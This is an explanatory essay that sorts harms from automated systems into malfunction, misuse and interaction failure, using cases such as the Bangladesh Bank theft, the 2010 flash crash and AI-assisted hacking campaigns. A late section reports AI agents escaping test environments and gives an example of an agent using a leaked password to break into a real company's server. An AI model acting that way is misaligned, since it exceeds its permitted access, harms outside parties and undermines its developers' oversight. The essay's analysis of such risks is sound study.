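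Luck played a large part in saving the rest. The address of the Manila branch included the word Jupiter, which was also in the name of a company under American sanctions, and Reuters found that this match had prompted closer scrutiny of the other orders. A bank handling the Sri Lankan payment noticed the misspelling of "foundation" and asked about it, and the $20 million came back. Bangladesh Bank lost $81 million, less than a tenth of what the thieves had tried to take.

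On Friday morning, staff in Dhaka found that the printer that made a paper record of each SWIFT message was not working. The thieves had disabled it, but it had broken down before, so staff assumed this was an ordinary fault. When they got it working on Saturday, they found queries from the New York Fed, which had closed for the weekend. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, and by Tuesday evening most of the money had left the Manila accounts. In 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

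The theft was misuse by outsiders. The Fed's software did what its designers had built it to do, which was to carry out complete orders that arrived through the proper channel. It rejected the incomplete orders and paid some of the complete ones. It could process a forged order as smoothly as a real one because the two looked the same. One could argue that the system malfunctioned, since its task was to pay its customers' orders and these came from somebody else, but that task is broader than the one the designers gave the software.

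### False stops on the Polish railways

About 20 trains stopped near Szczecin in north-western Poland on the evening of 25 August 2023, after someone broadcast a false emergency-stop signal by radio. Trains on the Polish network carry receivers that apply the brakes when they pick up this signal, so that a driver or signaller who sees danger can stop every train nearby at once. The old analogue radio could not check who sent the signal. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours.

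The sender also broadcast the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Similar signals stopped trains elsewhere in Poland that weekend, and police in Białystok, on the other side of the country, arrested two Polish men, one of them reportedly a police officer. The recordings may have come from a Russian agent, someone who wanted the railway to suspect Russia, or a prankster. Whoever it was, this was misuse, because the sender meant to stop trains that were in no danger. Investigators can often identify misuse without knowing the motive, though they need the motive to understand the crime.

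The brakes worked as designed. They were vulnerable because their designers reasonably wanted to make stopping easy. A train at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres a second, so if a signaller had to spend ten seconds proving his identity, it would travel another 330 metres towards the danger. Modern digital radio can check a sender almost instantly, but a railway has to equip its lines and trains with it before abandoning the old signal.

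Stopping a train is usually safe, which limited the harm to delay and alarm. Frequent false stops could do more damage by leading railway staff to doubt genuine ones. Parasuraman and Riley called this mistake disuse.

### Defrosting in French supermarkets

Supermarket freezers regularly warm up slightly to melt the ice on their cooling parts. During the night of 11 October 2026, attackers used this function to spoil food across France. They triggered long defrost cycles through refrigeration controllers that contractors monitor over the internet. Some cabinets and cold rooms stayed at 50°C for about six hours, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C*.

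Intermarché first counted about 150 of its stores among the victims, and its parent company later raised the figure to 300. The Business Times reports a total of about 700 stores across several chains. Paris prosecutors confirmed that the attack also started fires, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). No group has publicly claimed responsibility.

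The temperature rose slowly enough for a person to intervene, but in some stores nobody was there. Charles Dezon, who owns a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, believes the attack on his store began at about 11 p.m. He learned of it at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded because the heat had set off a sprinkler (Antena 3, *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța*, citing Le Monde). In Normandy, monitoring staff alerted store manager Jeremy Beziaud to odd temperatures, and he assumed his store had an isolated fault.

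Beziaud threw away €3,000 worth of products. Two stores in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost €270,000 between them, according to a French television report cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Across all 700 stores, losses the size of Beziaud's would total €2.1 million, and losses at the Haguenau average would total €94.5 million. Intermarché's chief executive gave a rough early estimate that the attack could cost French retailers tens of millions of euros, which falls within that range.

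This was misuse by outsiders, and supermarkets probably made it easier by neglecting a risk they knew about. Danfoss, the Danish maker of the controllers, said that most of the affected controllers were old models that no longer received software or security updates, and that it had long advised supermarkets to replace them. Danfoss has an interest in blaming its customers, but the risk was public knowledge. In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Claroty demonstrated serious weaknesses in one type of Danfoss controller, and a scan that month found 3,726 of that type still open to the public internet. A supermarket with thin profit margins can easily put off replacing a controller that still keeps food cold.

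### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Amazon in 2023, partly over a pricing algorithm code-named Project Nessie. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, the FTC alleges that Amazon used the algorithm to predict which products other online shops would raise prices on if Amazon did so first, and that this took more than a billion dollars from American shoppers.

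Suppose Amazon and a competitor both sell a toaster for $20, and the competitor's software automatically matches Amazon's price. Amazon's algorithm predicts this and raises the price to $22. The competitor's software follows, so customers have no reason to switch. If the two shops sell a million toasters between them, buyers pay $2 million more. Nobody has broken into either system, the companies have not spoken to each other, and both programs have worked as their owners intended.

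Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. It said it had used Nessie to prevent unusual cases in which its price matching made prices too low to be sustainable, and had stopped using it several years ago. On this account, Nessie was closer to a safeguard. If two shops keep matching each other's discounts, their software might cut the price of the $20 toaster to $9 when it costs $12 to supply, and either owner could reasonably want a program to prevent that.

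In both accounts Amazon wanted some prices to be higher than they would otherwise have been, so asking whether the plan would have worked without harm does not settle this dispute. Misuse also requires a harmful or illegitimate end, and a shop does nothing wrong by refusing to sell at a loss. A court would need to know which products the algorithm selected, how far their prices rose above competitive levels, and what Amazon's staff expected when they switched it on.

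No court has yet decided the case. In October, Amazon asked a federal judge in Washington state to drop the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*), a week after the judge refused to delay the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). In late November, the two sides were still arguing about which claims the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). Their economists disagreed in court on 4 December about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). The judge will decide the case without a jury, in a trial due to start in late March 2027.

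### Machines that work for the wrong person

In the cases of Bangladesh Bank, the Polish railways and the French supermarkets, the machines that did the damage worked correctly but followed instructions from people who had no right to give them. The Fed's software paid complete orders, the brakes answered a stop signal, and the freezers defrosted. If the FTC is right, Nessie also worked correctly, but its rightful owner used it for an illegitimate end. Misuse is often hard to notice because the system is still working. A broken system may stop or report an error, but one carrying out a harmful instruction may show nothing unusual until someone misses the money or finds water on the floor.

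However, the system that controls access often has a fault. A person close to the French prime minister told AFP that France's cybersecurity agency had found a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can use, in the Danish company's software. In Poland, no access check failed, because the old radio didn't have one.

Some attacks make the target fail. An attacker who floods a website with requests until it crashes causes the same failure as an accidental overload. Anything that breaks easily by accident may therefore tempt attackers too. After the American outages of November 2026, Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* how much easier a targeted attack would be if a tiny human error can bring down a major service. An attack would not necessarily be easier, because the technician at El Dorado had permission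 to touch the network and an outsider would first have to gain access. But an outsider who did gain access could choose the worst moment, which an accident would hit only by chance.

### A larger supply of attackers

Gaining access used to take skill and patience, which limited how many people could do it, but AI is loosening that limit. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining cheap AI models with programs that can plan and carry out a break-in. Security specialists had written these programs to test defences with the owner's permission, so the attackers are also misusing the programs, which work correctly but for the wrong people.

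The most prominent of them is ARTEX, which was the subject of an FBI alert on 13 November. In some of the incidents the FBI described, attackers went from choosing a target to holding high-level access in less than three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). The FBI found that ARTEX also reduced the expertise an attacker needs and let one group attack several organisations at once. The victims included banks, energy companies, telecommunications firms and government bodies.

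The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were old and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also thought the tools were easy to detect for now because they generate so much activity, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These findings are reassuring only for organisations that have kept up with their security.

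Lower costs can bring in more attackers even if no attack is new. Suppose a skilled criminal spends $3,000 worth of time on each attempt against a small firm and collects $20,000 one time in ten. He takes in $2,000 per attempt on average, so he loses $1,000 and will look for richer targets. If software can make the same attempt for $50, he gains $1,950 on average, and every small firm with similar defences becomes worth attacking. Old equipment that was safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack it, such as a supermarket's freezer controller, loses that protection.

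Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that dozens of the groups the company tracks increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. The model found one in 90 minutes. An attacker who works like this may not know which systems the agent will affect. If the agent shuts down a hospital's records when he only wanted to copy a file, he did not intend that harm, but the event is still misuse because he set the agent to break in.

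On 5 December the FBI announced that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Earlier that week the American cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the FBI described attackers who used AI for several stages of a break-in with limited human involvement. The FBI now wants a person to approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). That would be practical for a central bank's 35 unusual orders but not for millions of payments like the plumber's £50.

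The strongest models can do much more than the cheap ones that most of these attackers use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against such use. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network may have been better defended than many real ones.

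Some criminal groups are now limited by a shortage of people to collect the money. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, describes an American company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers asked the company to wait until they had capacity.

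## Harm with neither a malfunction nor a misuse

Automated systems can also do harm when all of them work properly and nobody is abusing them. Suppose Ann and Ben both list the same rare book online, and each lets a program set the price. Ann owns a copy and wants to undercut Ben slightly, so her program charges 99% of his price. Ben has no copy and would have to buy Ann's to fill an order, so his program charges 20% more than hers. Each time both programs update, the prices rise by almost 19%. If they update once a day, a $20 book costs about $3,500 after 30 days.

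Both programs charge what their owners asked them to, and neither owner is trying to cheat anyone. This is an interaction failure, which means harm from the combined behaviour of systems that each work as designed. Such harm does not clearly fit under either malfunction or misuse.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. A technology can also do harm earlier, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. They call that situation "structure".

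Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the European railways of 1914. On one account of the First World War, mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and many of the decisions that led to war were defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a similar example from nuclear strategy. If AI made hidden missile submarines easier to find, a frightened government might escalate a crisis early, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

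They also suggest recognising a structural risk by whether it would stay about as large if any one person or organisation behaved differently. They write that, for an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Another of their examples, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, fits this category less well. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. That pressure helps to explain the crash, but the crash was still a malfunction because the car's task included not hitting people.

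Structure can therefore cause malfunction or misuse without being a third kind of harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that structural risks overlap with the other two kinds, and that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Only cases like the railways, in which nothing malfunctioned and nobody misused anything, are a problem for the two-way division.

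Calling a harm "structural" also affects who gets the blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company that had switched off an emergency brake would therefore have good reason to call the resulting harm structural.

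### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought serious accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled one, trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture does not shut the canteen. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected accidents there however careful the staff were. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's own design, even if they are rare.

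*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which minor failures interact in unforeseen ways and lead to catastrophe, even if each part appears to work as intended. Most normal accidents therefore contain malfunctions. The American ground stop of November 2026, for example, involved a damaged fibre line, an unwanted setting and old routers. Perrow's theory explains why nobody can prevent every malfunction in a large network, but it does not require a third category beyond malfunction and misuse. An interaction failure in which no part fails is an extreme case.

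Other researchers replied that some organisations, including air traffic control, have run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because after an accident almost any system can look complex.

### Two classifications of AI risk

Recent classifications of AI risk include harm that has no single culprit. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include its effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

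Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks into four groups. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its actions will do harm. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm. Dafoe co-wrote the paper, and its definition of structural risks closely follows the 2019 article.

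The two schemes would probably sort some typical cases as follows.

| Case | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses an AI agent to break into a bank | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An agent overloads a power line, unaware that it needs repair | Malfunction | Mistake |
| An agent knowingly breaks a limit its developer set | Malfunction | Misalignment |
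| A developer uses its own AI to cheat customers | Malicious use | Outside the definition of misuse |
| Many firms' agents sell the same shares at once | Systemic risk | Structural risk |

DeepMind's definition of misuse has the same gap as the common definitions of AI safety and security, since a developer cannot act against its own wishes. Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences each one needs, and describe the groups as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. That is a fair reason for one company, but it means somebody else has to address those risks.

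Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of sorting risks into a single list of groups. One dimension is whether anyone intended the harm, and another is whether it came from one agent or several. The advantage is that a single event can be both "structural" and "deliberate", as the flash crash of 2010 may have been.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, with no news to explain either movement. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it.

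The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2.30 p.m., buy orders waiting in that market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

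Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If the buyers of those 900 quickly resell them to one another, the volume might rise to 20,000, and the program will then sell 1,800, even though the number of people who want to keep the contracts has not changed.

Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m., sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders traded with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The waiting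 buy orders fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped by another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing trades until an auction sets a new opening price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program kept selling into the rising market until about 2.51 p.m.

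The pause may not have been the only reason for the recovery. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found that reported prices for a large fund tracking the same index grew increasingly out of date as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to mark those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause and the late marks came only moments apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

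#### Shares for one cent

The fall in the E-mini set off a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. A pause at one firm hardly affects the market, but so many firms paused or withdrew at about the same time that some shares had almost no real buyers. The only offers left were placeholders, which market makers had set at absurd prices to meet a duty to keep quoting. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2.46 p.m. to one cent at 2.49, and were back at $39.51 by 2.50.

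The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. An investor whose $40 share sold automatically at $15 got it back, but one whose share sold at $18, a 55% drop, did not, even though the price was near $40 again within minutes.

#### Whether any program failed

No program seems to have malfunctioned. The selling program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, and the firms' pauses worked as designed. Knight Capital's software, by contrast, kept trading after it should have stopped. Kirilenko and colleagues studied trading records from more than 15,000 accounts and found that the 16 busiest fast traders followed the same pattern during the price fall as they had on the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. With the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, less than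 a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell.

The selling program ignored the price because Waddell & Reed had chosen one that followed volume alone. For an earlier sale, the company had used a mixture of manual orders and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. One could call the later program defective, since the company can hardly have wanted to sell into a collapse, but the program carried out the company's decision. That decision was deliberate, like the traffic engineer's decision to allow pedestrians ten seconds, though it may have been a bad one.

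The crash is a clear interaction failure but an awkward example of structural risk, because a different choice by one company would probably have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that the market was already so fragile that another large order might have started a crash on another day. Two single-day sales at least as large had caused no comparable crash in the previous 12 months, which suggests that conditions on the day also mattered. The market for US government debt also had a flash event, in October 2014.

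A computer model offers some support for this reply. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates a market and defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Such crashes occurred when the market included fast traders but not when it had only slow ones. The modellers chose how the traders behave, however, so the result shows how fast trading could produce a crash but not how much it contributed in 2010.

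### Navinder Sarao's false orders

Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, was manipulating the E-mini on the same day. He used spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. According to a court order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best price on offer. The program moved the orders whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible but almost never traded.

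Other traders saw what looked like a crowd of sellers and lowered their prices. Suppose Sarao sells 500 contracts, his false orders push the index price down one point, and he buys the contracts back. Each contract is worth $50 a point, so he makes $25,000.

On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in November 2016, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

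He admitted that he had manipulated the price that day and contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The CFTC points out that the regulators' preliminary report in 2010 linked such an imbalance to the crash. But an admission in a settlement is weak evidence about what moved a whole market, and he admitted only to contributing to the imbalance, not to causing the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the flash crash. They found that imbalances among orders far from the current price, like those he created, had little or no relationship to later price movements, and that any effect was tiny. They could not rule out that some trading programs were watching those distant orders and withdrew because of them. Their conclusion is fairly persuasive, because Waddell & Reed's order was about 20 times as large as Sarao's and consisted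 of real sales.

The timing fits this too. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2.40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The orders could have discouraged buyers earlier, but they were no longer in the market to push the price down when it collapsed.

The absence of spoofing from the regulators' 2010 account proves very little. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, said that investigators had the complete list of orders but did not look for spoofing because they did not have it in mind, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

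Sarao's spoofing was misuse whether or not it affected the crash, because his plan worked only if other people traded at prices he had distorted. The crash was not part of that plan. The day does not need a single label, since different people suffered different harms. A trader who sold a contract too cheaply at noon because of the false orders was a victim of misuse, while the investor who sold a $40 share for $18 was mainly a victim of an interaction failure.

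### Trading agents that respond alike

AI agents may make interaction failures in markets more likely if many of them respond similarly to the same triggers. Breeden warned in the Bank of England's June speech that such agents could amplify price swings in a crisis. The Bank is studying this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the experiment, in which AI agents manage investments in a simulated market. The experiment was still under way in June.

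*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven AI language models on 64 trading scenarios that varied in momentum, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. The researchers then removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded to that gap. This matters because traders who all buy an underpriced share help to correct its price. The remaining behaviour was still correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a firm may not gain much by choosing a different supplier.

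Correlated errors matter because adding more agents does not cancel them out. Suppose each agent typically misjudges a share's value by $1. If the errors are independent, the average judgement of 100 agents is typically wrong by 10 cents. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about 55 cents, and using a million agents would make it hardly any more accurate.

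*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair was equally correlated, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.7. It also describes a simulation that used AI models' measured decisions to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash.

None of this shows how such agents behave with real money. Seven models make only 21 pairs, which are not independent. The models also answered written scenarios, so no other traders reacted to their decisions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, found no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect a market.

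If a crash did follow, it could be a malfunction or an interaction failure, and prices might fall in exactly the same way in either case. Suppose 50 firms' agents run on the same model, and the model misinterprets a news report, causing them all to sell. This is a common-cause failure, like the one after CrowdStrike's update, which makes it a malfunction. Now suppose each agent interprets the report correctly, predicts that the others will sell, and tries to sell first. Each agent has served its owner well, so the crash is an interaction failure.

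### AI agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted

Harm caused by an agent pursuing a goal is hard to classify as malfunction or misuse, even when only one agent is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and broke into other systems. In a simplified example, developers tell an agent to fetch a file from a practice server. The server is down, so the agent finds a leaked password, enters a real company's server and copies the file from there.

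To that company, this looks like an attack. But it is not misuse by the developers, because their test would have worked just as well without the harm. The agent itself could be described quite well as intentionally misusing its access, like a dishonest employee. But that description leaves no one to punish or deter, which is much of the reason for identifying misuse.

An agent that escapes its test environment to fetch a file has malfunctioned if its developers told it to stay inside or built barriers to keep it there. Staying inside was then part of its task, and it failed at that part even though it fetched the file, like a kettle that boils water but gives electric shocks. A test environment is itself good evidence that the developers intended the agent to stay inside, so escapes from one are malfunctions.

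Harm caused by agents in ordinary work is harder to classify. Suppose a shop tells an agent to cut delivery costs, and the agent stops all deliveries to villages. If the shop's instructions also promised to serve every customer, the agent has malfunctioned. If nobody mentioned the villages, the agent has done what it was asked, like Wiener's bottle factory, and the harm comes from a bad instruction, which is neither a malfunction nor a misuse.

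Shah and colleagues would look instead at what the agent knew. An agent that thought the real server was part of the test made a mistake, while one that knew its developers would object was misaligned. They use "know" very broadly, to include habits a model learned in training, so nobody has to decide whether the model is conscious. Still, finding out what a model knew may be much harder than finding out what its developers wrote down.

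Their distinction is still useful to engineers. An agent trying to get a file may look for a way round each new barrier, whereas replacing a worn brake doesn't lead it to fail in some other way. Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider. Calling such a case a "malfunction" correctly describes what people intended, but it can mislead engineers about how the machine will behave.

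### A wider definition of "system"

Most of these cases count as malfunctions if "system" is defined more broadly. In the American ground stop, HPE's device may have worked correctly while the network around it malfunctioned. One could also say that every program worked on 6 May 2010 but the stock market malfunctioned, because its purpose is to find sensible prices and it priced Accenture at one cent. Some safety engineers already take this broader view. Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

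The argument works well when one organisation has given the whole combination a task. The FAA wanted its network to carry radio and radar signals, and AWS owned both of the programs whose timing emptied its directory. The stock market has no such owner. Under American law, regulators are supposed to keep markets fair and orderly, but thousands of firms trade there for their own purposes. As Kirilenko and colleagues point out, nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying and selling. If the market failed on 6 May, it failed at a task none of its traders had accepted. In 1914 the railways of rival countries had neither a regulator nor a common purpose to depart from.

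A wider definition of malfunction also makes it less clear who should fix the problem. If investigators conclude that "the market" malfunctioned, each firm can test its own program, find nothing wrong and carry on as before. The definition can cover misuse as well, and then it no longer helps anyone distinguish thefts from crashes. If the payment system includes banks, their employees and the police, then the theft from Bangladesh Bank was a malfunction too, because that system is meant to stop thieves.

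It is reasonable to treat parts as one system only if a single organisation sets the system's purpose and can change those parts. By that rule, the ground stop and the AWS outage are malfunctions, and the flash crash is still an interaction failure. An interaction failure can become a malfunction when an organisation takes on the task of preventing it. If the website that lists Ann's and Ben's books promises to block absurd prices and lets a price of $3,500 through, the website has malfunctioned, even though their two programs behave exactly as before. Within five weeks of the flash crash, the SEC had approved automatic trading pauses for every share in the S&P 500. If one of those shares fell to a cent today and trading did not pause, that would be a malfunction.

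## How malfunctions and attacks are mistaken for each other

A control room operator can see that something has gone wrong but usually not why. If the screen shows that a pump has stopped, the motor may have burnt out, a technician may have typed a wrong setting, or a stranger may have sent the pump a command. The failure is misuse only if someone intended it, and the operator can't see intent on the screen.

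Most operators suspect an ordinary fault first, and they are usually right. Suppose a network has 1,000 faults a year and an attacker causes ten of them. Engineers who always assume an ordinary fault will be right 99% of the time. They should start to doubt that assumption when a fault returns after a proper repair. If ordinary faults return 5% of the time and faults caused by an attacker return 80% of the time, one return raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 14%, and a second raises it to about 72%. In practice, suspicion should grow more slowly, because an engineer who misunderstood an ordinary fault the first time may well misunderstand it again.

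Attackers can take advantage of the habit of treating failures as routine. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank disabled a printer that had broken down before, so staff saw nothing odd when it stopped working. The public often makes the opposite mistake and takes a malfunction for an attack. When the system that sends safety notices to American pilots failed in 2023 and stopped flights nationwide, many people feared a cyberattack. The FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

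### Sewage at Maroochy

In early 2000 the new control system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people north of Brisbane, Australia, began to go wrong. The sewers had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that took instructions and sent alarms by radio. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss reconstruct what followed, largely from court records, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*.

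Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, later said that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. This was a reasonable guess, because a contractor, Hunter Watertech, had only just installed the system. But after engineers reinstalled all the software and checked the system, the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically.

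The system had kept no log of its radio traffic, so nobody could look up where the changes came from. Hunter Watertech gave the problem to an employee named Yager, who began recording every message. The faulty messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but he inspected the station and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to come from somebody else's equipment.

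On 16 March Yager found he was exchanging messages with station 14, which no longer existed. He blocked it, but the intruder briefly shut his computer out of the network and came back as station 1.

The intruder was Vitek Boden, who had supervised the installation for Hunter Watertech for about two years and knew the system better than most of the council's own technical staff. He had resigned in December 1999, and the council had turned him down for a job in January. He drove around the district with stolen radio equipment, sending commands to the pumps. On 23 April police, who already suspected him, stopped his car about an hour after the evening's last intrusion. They found a pumping-station computer set to identify itself as station 4, the number the intruder had just been using.

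About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the main spill to 26 March, ten days after the engineers confirmed that a person was responsible. They still did not know where the attacker was, and the field workers the council sent to run pumps by hand could not keep up. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000.

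At his trial Boden argued that a system malfunction or mistakes by staff could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to three identical sets of messages sent on one day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution blamed him only for the set from 004, and two engineers said maintenance staff had sent the others while trying to repair the damage. The court convicted Boden and sentenced him to two years in prison. His argument failed mainly because his laptop's startup and shutdown times matched the attacks in Yager's log. Still, the argument had some basis, because a new control system always has some genuine faults. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Maroochy's system had up to three or four faults a day before the attacks, and the number did not return to normal until October.

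### The Post Office and Horizon

For more than a decade, the British Post Office mistook software faults for theft and fraud by the people who ran its branches. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's total. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally required the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

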